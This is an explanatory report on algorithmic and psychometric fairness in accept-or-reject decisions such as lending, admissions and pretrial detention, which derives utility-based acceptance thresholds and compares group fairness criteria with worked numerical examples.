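# Judging the Fairness of Accept-or-Reject Decisions by the Utilities of Their Outcomes

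## What are the four outcomes of an accept-or-reject decision?

An accept-or-reject decision is a choice between two ways of treating a person, such as granting or refusing a loan, made before anyone can know the fact it should depend on. That fact might be whether a loan applicant would repay, whether a college applicant would graduate, or whether a patient would recover under a treatment with heavy side effects. The decision-maker has a probability, now often produced by a statistical model, and a rule that turns the probability into a yes or a no.

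A rule applied to thousands of people also distributes gains and losses among social groups, and scholars have long argued about when that distribution is unfair. Psychometricians, who study mental and educational tests, took up the question in the 1960s (Mitchell, Potash et al., *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, 2018). Computer scientists returned to it in the 2010s under the name of algorithmic fairness. Most of the resulting fairness tests compare rates, such as the share of each group that is accepted or the share for whom the rule makes an error. The alternative is to assign a number to what each outcome is worth to the people concerned and compare the groups by those numbers.

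The decision-maker accepts or rejects a person, the decision subject. Two possible decisions and two possible states of the subject give four outcomes.

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The borrower gets the loan and repays it. The student gets a place and graduates. The patient gets the treatment and recovers. | The borrower gets the loan and defaults. The student gets a place and drops out. The patient suffers the side effects and does not recover. |
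| Reject | The bank refuses someone who would have repaid. The college turns away a future graduate. The patient misses a treatment that would have worked. | The bank refuses someone who would have defaulted. The college turns away someone who would have dropped out. The patient is spared a useless treatment. |

Statisticians call this layout a confusion matrix. Its top row holds the true positives and false positives, and its bottom row holds the false negatives and true negatives. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that having only two states removes the distinction between small and large mistakes. A borrower who misses only the last payment is counted in the same cell as one who never pays at all.

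"Good" here means good from the decision-maker's point of view. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) require only that a decision-maker who knew the state would want to accept in the good state and reject in the bad one. In their medical example, the state is whether the patient has the disease the treatment is for, so the "good" state is being ill. They place no requirements on the decision subject's values.

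### One outcome, two values

There is reason to leave the subject's values free, because the same outcome can have different values for the decision maker and the subject. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank loan in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*. For the applicant, they score a repaid loan at +10, because she can use the money as planned, and a default at −5, because she ends up in debt. A refusal scores −1 if she would have repaid, because she loses time applying elsewhere, and 0 if she would have defaulted, because she has missed nothing. The bank earns the interest if she repays, loses the sum lent if she defaults, and neither gains nor loses if it refuses her. For a loan of size s at interest rate z, with a repayment probability p, the bank's expected profit is p·z·s − (1 − p)·s. On a loan of 1,000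 at the 10 per cent interest that they assume, repayment earns the bank 100 and default costs it 1,000. The bank therefore loses ten times as much from a default as it gains from repayment, whereas the borrower loses half as much as she gains.

In secured lending, the borrower can have much more at stake than the lender. *When fairness metrics fail* (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024) considers a mortgage on a house worth 300,000, towards which the buyer puts 90,000. By its estimates, the buyer ends up with 310,000 after repaying, 160,000 after defaulting, and 190,000 if the bank refuses and the buyer keeps renting. A default therefore leaves the buyer 30,000 worse off than a refusal, while the bank can recover most or all of its money by selling the house. For a college place, the paper uses 170,000 as the gain from finishing and, in a version with heavy student debt, −60,000 for dropping out.

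In these cases both parties dislike the accept-bad cell, though perhaps not equally, but in other cases one party may benefit from it. When a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, release counts as acceptance, and the bad state is that the defendant would commit a crime if released. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) uses this case to separate the individual's interests from society's, since a high-risk defendant may well benefit from release while other people are harmed.

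Authors also disagree about the bottom row. Hertweck and colleagues rank the rejected good-state applicant below the rejected bad-state one, assigning them −1 and 0. Fadina and Schmidt find the opposite order plausible for colleges, because someone able to finish a degree probably has better prospects in other lines of work too. Both can be right, because Hertweck and colleagues count only what a person gains or loses through the decision, while Fadina and Schmidt count how well her life is likely to go after it. The difference matters when comparing groups, because on the second way of counting, a group with more good-state members will look better off even if the lender refuses everyone.

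Mitchell and colleagues list the assumptions behind describing a decision with only four numbers for each party. One is that each decision can be evaluated separately, although refusing a loan to one member of a family may damage another's ability to repay. Another is that people can be treated symmetrically, so losing a loan for an education counts the same as losing one for a holiday home. A third is that all the decisions can be evaluated in one batch, which leaves out how people change their behaviour in response to the rule.

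Notation also differs between these papers. The index 10 stands for an accepted person in the bad state in Wilms and Heitz, who write the decision first, but for a rejected person in the good state in Fadina and Schmidt, who write the state first. Wilms and Heitz also use u for the decision-maker and v for the subject, while other authors do the reverse. In Mitchell and colleagues, the digit 1 means repaying and getting the loan in the lending case, but rearrest and detention in the pretrial case. To avoid confusion, this report uses whole words and always puts the decision first. So u(accept, bad) is the decision subject's utility when the decision-maker accepts and the state is bad, and v(accept, bad) is the decision-maker's utility from the same outcome.

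### What a utility is

Numbers like +10 and −5 are partly arbitrary. Their meaning comes from a theory that goes back to 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from a person's preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four conditions, or axioms, that those preferences must meet.

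- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after someone mixes both with the same chance of the same third thing.

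Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions exactly when one can assign a number to each outcome so that she always ranks gambles by their expected utility, that is, by the average of the numbers weighted by the probabilities. For a decision subject whose chance of being in the good state is p, the two averages are:

Expected utility of acceptance = p × u(accept, good) + (1 − p) × u(accept, bad)

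Expected utility of rejection = p × u(reject, good) + (1 − p) × u(reject, bad)

Gambles also provide a way to measure utilities. In the encyclopedia's example, somebody ranks three holiday destinations, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third. We ask her what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would be just as good as Bangkok for certain. If she answers three quarters, the utility of Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. A loan applicant could answer a similar question. If a refusal would be exactly as good to her as a loan that she has an even chance of repaying, then the utility of refusal is halfway between those of defaulting and repaying. Suitable numbers would be −10 for defaulting, 0 for refusal and +10 for repaying.

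The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The holiday-maker's answer fits a scale with Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1 just as well as one with 1, 4 and 5, because multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which gamble has the higher average. Hertweck and colleagues suggest fixing two of the four cells at 0 and 1 and expressing the others relative to them, which turns their +10, −5, −1 and 0 into 1, −0.5, −0.1 and 0. Because the zero point is arbitrary, an outcome at 10 is not "twice as good" as one at 5. A negative number means only that an outcome is worse than the one set at 0, which in lending examples is usually a refusal, so it doesn't necessarily indicate harm. The theorem also doesn't let us compare one person's 10 with another's.

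Utilities here represent a person's preferences among outcomes, which may not match the money or pleasure those outcomes bring her. Money can stand in for utility where the sums are small or the decision-maker is a firm. But someone whose whole savings are 1,000 dollars may sensibly decline to swap them for a 20 per cent chance of 10,000, even though the gamble is worth 2,000 dollars on average, because her utility rises less steeply than the dollars do. Similarly, a parent may prefer the outcome in which her children go to college and she lives less comfortably, and that outcome then has the higher utility for her, however much pleasure it gives her.

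Not everyone's preferences fit the axioms. The best-known example, from the French economist Maurice Allais, violates the independence axiom. Suppose one ticket is drawn from a hundred. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The same people often prefer a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. The first choice requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utilities can produce both. The pair of choices may be a mistake, or certainty may have a value of its own that an average leaves out. If an applicant values certainty in this way, a table of four utilities only approximates their preferences.

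Debates about fairness do not always use "utility" in the same sense as expected utility theory. Hertweck and colleagues keep the theory's arithmetic but define the decision subject's utility as what people have objective reasons to desire, and they propose getting the numbers from stakeholders and experts. These numbers may differ from a person's preferences, since she may badly want a loan that she has good reason to avoid. Whoever fills in the table has to decide whether the numbers stand for what people prefer or what they have objective reasons to desire.

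### A lender and two groups

The later arguments use an example in which a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Each applicant has one of three repayment chances, and these chances are accurate in both groups. In each group, for instance, seven in ten applicants with a chance of 0.7 would repay.

| Repayment chance | Applicants in A | of whom would repay | Applicants in B | of whom would repay |
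|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 28 | 40 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 40 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 100 | 58 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members in the good state. For A it is (36 + 28 + 6)/100 = 0.70, and for B it is (18 + 28 + 12)/100 = 0.58.

Every applicant, in either group, has the same four utilities, and so does the lender for every loan:

| | Applicant (u) | Lender (v) |
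|---|---|---|
| Accept, good | +10 | +1 |
| Accept, bad | −10 | −4 |
| Reject, good | 0 | 0 |
| Reject, bad | 0 | 0 |

The two columns use separate scales, so the applicant's 10 is not ten times the lender's 1, but we can compare how each party views the same loan. If an applicant has a 0.7 chance of repaying, her expected utility from acceptance is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, which is higher than the 0 from a refusal. The lender's is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, which is lower than 0. Each party's acceptance threshold is the repayment chance above which accepting has the higher expected utility for that party. This applicant's repayment chance is between the two thresholds.

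### The rates that people usually compare

Suppose that the lender nevertheless accepts everyone with a chance of 0.7 or more, perhaps because a regulator wants more lending. On average the four outcomes then occur this often:

| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 64 | 16 | 46 | 14 |
| Rejected | 6 | 14 | 12 | 28 |

Acceptance parity, which most papers call demographic or statistical parity, is the simplest criterion. It ignores the state and requires equal acceptance rates:

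P(accept | A) = P(accept | B)

Here the rates are 80/100 = 0.80 and 60/100 = 0.60, so they don't satisfy acceptance parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to this criterion on two grounds. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting the same percentage of each group, even if it chose carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Second, a lender who could foresee who would repay, and accepted exactly those people, would violate it by taking 70 applicants from A and 58 from B.

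Their own proposals compare like with like. Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates among people in the good state:

P(accept | good, A) = P(accept | good, B)

Of those who would repay, the lender accepts 64/70, or about 0.91, in group A and 46/58, or about 0.79, in group B. Equalized odds keeps this condition and adds the same one for people in the bad state:

P(accept | bad, A) = P(accept | bad, B)

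These rates are 16/30, about 0.53, and 14/42, about 0.33. The rule fails here too.

Predictive parity turns the question round and looks at the people whom the lender has accepted. It requires that equal shares of them be in the good state:

P(good | accept, A) = P(good | accept, B)

The shares are 64/80 = 0.80 and 46/60, about 0.77. This gap is the smallest of the four, and a stricter lender that accepted only applicants with a 0.9 chance of repaying would remove it. Nine in ten accepted applicants would then repay in either group, although A would still have twice as many accepted applicants.

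Which of these rates a person cares about depends on her role in the decision. An applicant knows, or believes she knows, whether she would repay, and wants to be treated like others who would do the same. The lender knows whom it accepted and wants to know how those loans turned out. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* draws this contrast for workers and employers, and Mitchell and colleagues draw it for decision subjects and decision-makers generally.

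The two points of view conflict arithmetically. Among accepted people, the ratio of good to bad equals the ratio in the whole group multiplied by P(accept | good)/P(accept | bad). Equalized odds makes the second factor the same for both groups, but the first is 70/30 in A and 58/42 in B. The products therefore differ, and predictive parity fails unless the lender accepts no defaulters. A conflict of this kind became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that about the same share of black and white defendants with that label were later rearrested. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the two sides' definitions could not both be met, because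 rearrest rates were unequal and prediction was imperfect.

None of these rates measures whether acceptance benefited the person. Mitchell and colleagues note in passing that a loan to someone unable to repay could hurt her credit score. With u(accept, bad) at −10, the 16 accepted defaulters in group A and the 14 in group B would all have been better off with a refusal. The higher acceptance rate among group A's defaulters is therefore not an advantage to them.

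## When do the utilities say accept, and for whom?

The lender knows only each applicant's chance of repaying, so it can't tell beforehand who will default. It needs to know how high that chance must be for accepting to be better than rejecting, and this threshold can be different for the lender than for the applicant.

### Deriving the threshold

For a decision subject whose chance of being in the good state is p, acceptance is at least as good as rejection when its expected utility is at least as high:

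p × u(accept, good) + (1 − p) × u(accept, bad) ≥ p × u(reject, good) + (1 − p) × u(reject, bad)

Moving every term with p to the left and every term with (1 − p) to the right gives

p × [u(accept, good) − u(reject, good)] ≥ (1 − p) × [u(reject, bad) − u(accept, bad)]

Call the first bracket b. It is what the subject gains from acceptance if she is in the good state. Call the second bracket c, which is what she loses from acceptance if she is in the bad state. The condition is now p × b ≥ (1 − p) × c. If b and c are both positive, adding p × c to both sides and dividing by b + c leaves

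p ≥ c/(b + c)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. Replacing u with v gives the decision-maker's threshold. In terms of odds, the condition is p/(1 − p) ≥ c/b, so a party that loses four times as much from a bad acceptance as it gains from a good one needs at least four good acceptances for every bad one.

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, reduce the decision-maker's four utilities to two differences in this way. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, adds that the choice depends on a single number, because doubling both b and c leaves the threshold unchanged. For the borrower whom Hertweck and colleagues score at +10, −5, −1 and 0, b is 10 − (−1) = 11 and c is 0 − (−5) = 5, so her threshold is 5/16, or about 0.31. The rescaled scores make b 1.1 and c 0.5, which gives the same threshold.

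The choice also doesn't depend on whether the table includes the better prospects that a future graduate would have anyway. Including them adds the same amount to u(accept, good) and u(reject, good), which leaves b unchanged.

The two tables give different totals, though, as one of Elkan's examples shows. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants comes with a table of costs: 0 for either correct decision, 1 for refusing someone who would repay, and 5 for lending to someone who defaults. Elkan objects that a refusal brings the bank the same cash flow whichever kind of customer it refuses, so the two refusal entries ought to be equal. The correct cash flows are +1 for a loan that is repaid, −5 for a default, and 0 for either refusal. With one customer in each of the four cells, the bank loses 4 overall. With four customers who all borrow and repay, it gains 4, which is 8 better. The table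 of costs gives totals of 6 and 0 for the same two cases, a difference of only 6, so it would mislead anyone using it to add up how well people fare. It still leads the bank to the right decisions, because b is 1 and c is 5 in both tables. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package, calculates a threshold of 0.83 from the faulty table, and the correct table gives the same threshold, 5/6.

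If one of the two differences is not positive, there may be no threshold. For example, a defendant awaiting trial may gain from release whether or not she would commit a crime. Her c is then negative, and detention is not better for her at any probability. Elkan says in such cases that one row of the table "dominates" the other.

### The applicant's threshold and the lender's

In the lending example, an applicant gains 10 from a loan she repays and loses 10 from one on which she defaults. Her threshold is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. The lender gains 1 and loses 4, so its threshold is 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8. Compared with a refusal, which is worth 0 to both, a loan has these expected utilities:

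| Repayment chance | For the applicant | For the lender | Who gains from the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +8 | +0.5 | Both |
| 0.7 | +4 | −0.5 | Only the applicant |
| 0.3 | −4 | −2.5 | Neither |

A lender that follows its own utilities accepts 40 applicants from group A and 20 from group B. It refuses the 40 applicants in each group whose chance of repaying is 0.7, although all of them would do better with a loan. It also refuses those whose chance is 0.3, which is the right decision by the applicants' utilities too, because anyone with a chance below 0.5 is better off without the loan.

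If the applicants' threshold applied instead, the lender would accept 80 from A and 60 from B, as it did under the regulator's rule. It would gain 30 in total on the 60 safest loans and lose 40 on the other 80, for a net loss of 10. Charging more interest would lower the lender's threshold. If a repaid loan were worth about 1.7 to the lender instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.7. But the applicant pays the extra interest, which lowers u(accept, good) and raises her own threshold.

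A lender can also gain by accepting people who would be better off rejected. Suppose the lender holds collateral and loses only 0.25 from a default. Its threshold is then 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so it is willing to lend to people with a 0.3 chance of repaying, who would lose 4 each on average. Some of them may still apply because they overestimate their chance of repaying, and a refusal would protect them.

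A regulator may want a threshold that takes account of both parties. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) accept that a bank's best threshold may not be the best one for society, but point out that once somebody has fixed the trade-off between private and public utility, the best rule is again a threshold. In the example, a loan to someone with a chance of 0.7 lowers the lender's expected utility by 0.5 and raises the applicant's by 4. The loan increases the combined total if one unit of the applicant's utility counts for more than an eighth of a unit of the lender's. At exactly an eighth, the combined b is 2.25 and the combined c is 5.25, which puts the threshold at 0.7. The regulator has to supply this exchange rate because the two utility tables don't contain it.

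### The same rule in statistics and medicine

The formula follows a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, which describes a decision in terms of states, acts and consequences. A state is a way the world might be, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Here the acts are accepting and rejecting, the states are good and bad, and the consequences are the four cells of the table. Savage showed that if a person's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, we can derive both her utilities and her probabilities from them. In his theory, probabilities can therefore differ from person to person, and an applicant who knows she is about to lose her job should use a lower probability of repayment than the lender does. The lending example avoids this complication by assuming that both parties have the same accurate probabilities.

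Computer scientists study the same problem as cost-sensitive classification, in which a program sorts cases into two classes and some mistakes are worse than others. Ordinary classifiers pick whichever class is more probable, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 and is right only when b equals c. In Elkan's example, b and c differ. A card company is deciding whether to approve a payment of x dollars. Approving an honest payment earns 2 per cent of x, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of x. Refusing an honest payment annoys the customer, which Elkan prices at 20 dollars, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth 20 dollars because it may prevent further fraud. So b is 0.02x + 20 and c is x + 20. For a payment of 100 dollars, the company should approve if the chance that the payment is honest is at least 0.85. For 1,000 dollars the threshold is 0.96, so the company should refuse a payment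 that is 95 per cent likely to be honest. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each case has its own threshold when costs vary from case to case like this.

Doctors use the formula to decide when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This equals H/(B + H), which is c/(b + c) with B for b and H for c. If the doctor can also order a test, there are two thresholds, one for testing and one for treating without a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives both. A lender that can ask for more documents before deciding is in a similar position.

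Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the formula works only if the four utilities don't change with the probability. Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot and might have another. Doctors diagnose a recurrence by finding a new clot, which is also the harm that the treatment should prevent, so a careless analysis counts the clot in both the probability and the utilities. They suggest treating the underlying condition as certain and asking how likely a new clot must be for the treatment to be worth its harms. This threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. If the treatment did as much harm as a 2 per cent risk of a clot and prevented 80 per cent of clots, the threshold would be 2.5 per cent. Utilities can also change with the probability in lending. If applicants with low repayment chances also tend to default earlier, when they still owe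 most of the money, the lender's c rises as p falls, and the lender cannot use the same pair of utilities for every applicant.

### One threshold for every group

So far the calculation has dealt with one person at a time. For a whole population, compare a decision rule with refusing everyone. Each accepted person adds p × b − (1 − p) × c to the expected total. If t is the threshold c/(b + c), we can rewrite this as

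(b + c) × (p − t)

The amount is positive for everyone above t and negative for everyone below it, so accepting exactly the people above t gives the highest total. The expression has no term for a person's group, so if b and c are the same for everyone, the threshold is too.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove this for the detention of defendants before trial. They score a rule by the number of violent crimes it prevents, minus a fixed amount, counted in crimes, for each person it detains. The best rule detains a defendant when her chance of committing a violent crime is at least as high as that amount. If the amount is half a crime, the rule detains everyone whose risk is 50 per cent or more, whatever their race. The theorem also shows that if a rule must detain equal shares of each group, or equal shares of those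 in each group who would not have offended, the best such rule generally needs different thresholds for different groups and scores lower.

Mitchell and colleagues use the term "single-threshold fairness" for the idea that people with equal scores should be treated equally. They point out that a single threshold maximises utility within each group as well as overall. It need not produce equal rates across groups. Using data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that a single threshold detaining 30 per cent of all defendants would detain 40 per cent of black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. The lender's threshold of 0.8 likewise accepts 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

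Whether a single threshold is also good for the people it sorts depends on whose utilities set it. A longer 2023 paper, also called *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, uses screening for diabetes as its main case. If early treatment is worth 50 times the expense and discomfort of the test, it is best to screen everyone with a risk of 2 per cent or more. The patient gets most of the benefit and bears most of the discomfort, so the rule that is best for each patient is also best in total. Corbett-Davies and Goel extend this reasoning to loans, because a borrower enjoys the benefits of the loan and bears the fees and the damaged credit record if she defaults. But this reasoning supports a single threshold at the applicants' 0.5, or between that and the lender's 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 maximises the lender's utility within each group, at the expense of the 80 applicants with a 0.7 chance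 of repaying.

### What the result assumes

The proof holds only if b and c are the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume they are, partly because individual costs and benefits are hard to estimate. If one group has more to lose from a bad acceptance, its threshold is higher. Whether a decision-maker may act on such a difference is a moral question that the proof does not address.

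It also requires utilities that add up across people. That is reasonable for a bank making many small loans, but less so for a college, where the value of admitting one student may depend on who else is in the class. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention that a diverse student body may benefit all students, and concede that threshold rules are of limited use when such effects are large. Adding utilities also means that a gain of 4 counts the same whoever receives it, so someone who cares more about gains to the worse-off has no reason to want the highest total.

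Finally, the probabilities have to be accurate in each group. The usual check is calibration. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains that, of the people given a probability of z, about a fraction z should turn out to be positive cases. A model can rank people correctly without being calibrated, but *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that such a score isn't enough for a threshold based on costs. If the errors in the probabilities differ between groups, the same threshold corresponds to a different actual risk in each group. The 2023 paper gives an example from diabetes screening. Asian Americans have a higher risk of diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a model that ignores race underestimates the risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. A nominal threshold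 of 1.5 per cent then works like a threshold of about 3 per cent for Asian patients and 1 per cent for white patients.

Even calibration is not sufficient, because a calibrated model can still ignore most of the information about a person. Suppose the lender looks at each applicant's records in group A, but gives everyone in group B the group's average chance of 0.58. The scores in B are calibrated, since 58 of the 100 would repay. But nobody in B reaches 0.8, so the 20 applicants with a true chance of 0.9 are refused loans. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a similar case in which a malicious decision-maker releases all white defendants by labelling them all average risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel liken the strategy to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. In the lending example, it would also cost the lender 10 in forgone gains, so a lender that cared only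 about its own total would not want to do this on purpose, but it might do so carelessly by leaving out information that matters mostly for one group.

### When there are not enough places

The formula assumes that the decision-maker can accept everyone above the threshold. Suppose that a public lender adopts the applicants' threshold of 0.5 but has money for only 100 loans, and 140 applicants are above 0.5. Since (b + c) × (p − t) rises with p, the lender does best to accept the applicants with the highest chances first until the money runs out. It accepts the 60 applicants with a chance of 0.9 and has 40 loans left for the 80 applicants with a chance of 0.7. The cut-off has risen from 0.5 to 0.7. With money for only 60 loans, it would rise further, and nobody with a chance of 0.7 would get a loan. With money for more than 140 loans, the cut-off would stay at 0.5 and the lender would keep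 the money left over.

The cut-off is higher because a loan to one applicant uses up money that could have gone to someone with a chance of 0.7, who would have gained 4. Subtracting 4 from both acceptance cells turns b into 6 and c into 14, so the cut-off becomes 14/20, or 0.7. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove a general version for detention. They show that choosing the best people to detain when the number is fixed is the same problem as choosing them with no fixed number but with a set amount of utility subtracted for each detention. That amount equals the risk of the last person detained.

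The lender can no longer do what is best for every applicant, and Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that policymakers might then put the well-being of certain groups first. In the example, they could do so without lowering the applicants' total expected gain. If the lender draws lots for the last 40 loans, about 20 go to each group, and it accepts about 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. If it gives all 40 to group B, it accepts 40 from A and 60 from B. The total expected gain is 640 either way.

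## Is it unfair to value the same outcome differently for different groups?

A single threshold is best for the decision-maker only if it values each outcome the same for everyone. Suppose the lender dislikes dealing with group B and values each loan to its members at 0.6 less than the same loan to a member of group A. The threshold for group B rises from 0.8 to 4.6/5, or 0.92, and the lender rejects the group's 20 applicants with a 0.9 chance of repaying. If the lender instead wants more customers from group B and values each loan to them at 0.6 more, the threshold falls to 3.4/5, or 0.68, and the lender also accepts the group's 40 applicants with a 0.7 chance. Most people would call the penalty prejudice, and many would defend the bonus, although the two calculations differ only in whether the 0.6 is subtracted or added.

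### The testing debate of the 1970s

Psychometricians came to this question after trying for about ten years to define fairness without utilities. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 had outlawed discrimination by larger employers and federally funded universities, and critics asked whether ability tests discriminated in ways the law now forbade. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the definitions that followed. In 1966 Robert Guion called it unfair when people with equal chances of success on the job have unequal chances of being hired. In 1968 Anne Cleary called a test biased if it consistently overpredicts or underpredicts one group's performance. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that acceptance rates should be proportional to success rates, so that if 50 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another would succeed at a college, their acceptance rates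 should be in the ratio 50 to 80. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, then proposed equal opportunity, with the same name and definition that Hardt and colleagues used four decades later.

These definitions often require different cut-offs for the same applicants, and there was no agreed way to choose among them. Alan Gross and Wen-huey Su argued in 1975 that the choice was about utilities. Su (1976) developed the argument in *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection*, proposing that a college should state what each outcome is worth to it for each group and then choose the cut-offs with the highest expected utility. Whether people think the result fair will depend on whether they agree with the stated utilities, so "a universal procedure for fair selection can never exist".

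Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick reached a similar conclusion in a 1976 article. According to Roach's *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection* (1984), they examined nine models and rejected most of them, partly because several had an equally plausible converse. If it is fair to accept the same share of each group's applicants who would succeed, it seems just as fair to reject the same share of each group's applicants who would fail. A college that meets one of these conditions will usually violate the other. Petersen and Novick thought that meeting both required equal base rates, which Hutchinson and Mitchell identify as a mistake. Meeting both, known as equalized odds, is possible with unequal base rates, but a college with an imperfect test and one cut-off for each group would need some luck to achieve it.

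Petersen and Novick recommended Gross and Su's model because it requires "an explicit public statement of utilities for each subpopulation" (quoted in Roach). They saw a high social utility in reducing disadvantage and wanted institutions to include it openly in the calculation. *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection* (Petersen, 1976) works out the mathematics for selection with and without a fixed number of places.

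### The best cut-offs when places are limited

In Su's model, a college has a fixed number of places and applicants from two groups, and a test score gives some information about who would succeed. The college assigns four utilities to each group, eight in all. As before, only b and c matter in each group, here the college's gain from accepting someone who would succeed and its loss from accepting someone who would fail. If p is the chance of success of the last person accepted in a group, the best pair of cut-offs satisfies

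p₁ × b₁ − (1 − p₁) × c₁ = p₂ × b₂ − (1 − p₂) × c₂

where 1 stands for the minority and 2 for the majority. Each side is the expected gain from the last person accepted. To see why the two must be equal, suppose that the last minority applicant accepted brings an expected gain of 0.4 and the last majority applicant brings 0.1. The college could take the place from that majority applicant, give it to the next minority applicant, who is almost as good as the last one, and gain nearly 0.3. It can keep making such exchanges until the two gains are equal. With unlimited places, it would go on accepting people until both gains reached zero, and each group would have its own threshold, c/(b + c).

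If b and c are the same in both groups, the condition reduces to p₁ = p₂, which means the last person accepted has the same chance of success in each group, as Guion's definition requires. So Guion's definition, which does not involve utilities, gives the best cut-offs for a college that values the two groups' outcomes equally. Su found that Cleary's definition gives nearly the same cut-offs.

Raju, Steinhaus and colleagues, in *A Logistic Regression Model for Personnel Selection*, derive the same condition using a different curve for the chance of success. They point out that a single cut-off accepts a smaller share of a group that tends to score lower, and that an employer can avoid this "by defining the utilities differently for the two groups". Usually, as with Su's college, the decision-maker first settles what the outcomes are worth and then works out whom to accept. This employer starts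 with the acceptance rates it wants and looks for utilities that produce them, so the utilities describe the decision but give no reason for it.

Changing the utilities can have a large effect on acceptance rates. Su calculated the best cut-offs for 1,458 invented situations in which the minority made up 30 per cent of applicants. She varied the base rates, the accuracy of the test, the number of places and the utilities. When there were places for a fifth of the applicants and the utilities were equal, the minority had the higher acceptance rate in 36 of 81 situations. She then doubled the loss from rejecting a minority applicant who would succeed and halved the loss from accepting one who would fail. The minority then had the higher rate in 74 of the 81, and its average lead in acceptance rates grew from 7 to 48 percentage points.

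### The utilities implied by a fairness rule

One can also use the condition to work backwards from the cut-offs that a fairness rule requires to the utilities that would make those cut-offs the best ones. Su did this for ten situations that Cole had devised, each with 100 minority and 400 majority applicants for 100 places. In case D, the minority has a lower base rate and the test predicts its members' success less well. Case D′ swaps the two groups' characteristics.

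| | Case D | Case D′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, minority and majority | 16% and 50% | 50% and 16% |
| Correlation of test and performance, minority and majority | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Accepted if utilities are equal, minority and majority | 0 and 100 | 72 and 28 |
| Accepted under equal opportunity, minority and majority | 17 and 83 | 24 and 76 |
| Chance of success at the equal-opportunity cut-offs, minority and majority | 0.25 and 0.73 | 0.70 and 0.24 |

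The chances of success in the last row follow from the cut-offs. In case D, the minority cut-off is 0.97 standard deviations above the group's average score. Because the correlation between score and performance is 0.4, a person with that score is expected to perform 0.39 standard deviations above the group's average, and actual performance varies around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.92. Success requires a performance 1.0 standard deviations above that average, so the chance is about 0.25.

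To find the implied utilities, set the other three losses, c₁, b₂ and c₂, to 1. The condition becomes p₁ × b₁ − (1 − p₁) = 2p₂ − 1, which gives

b₁ = 2p₂/p₁ − 1

In case D, b₁ is 2 × 0.73/0.25 − 1, or about 4.8. A college that follows equal opportunity acts as if rejecting a minority applicant who would succeed were 4.8 times as bad as rejecting a majority applicant who would succeed. In case D′, b₁ is 2 × 0.24/0.70 − 1, or about −0.3, so the college acts as if it benefited from rejecting minority applicants who would succeed. It accepts 24 of them instead of the 72 it would accept with equal utilities, and gives the other places to majority applicants with much lower chances of success.

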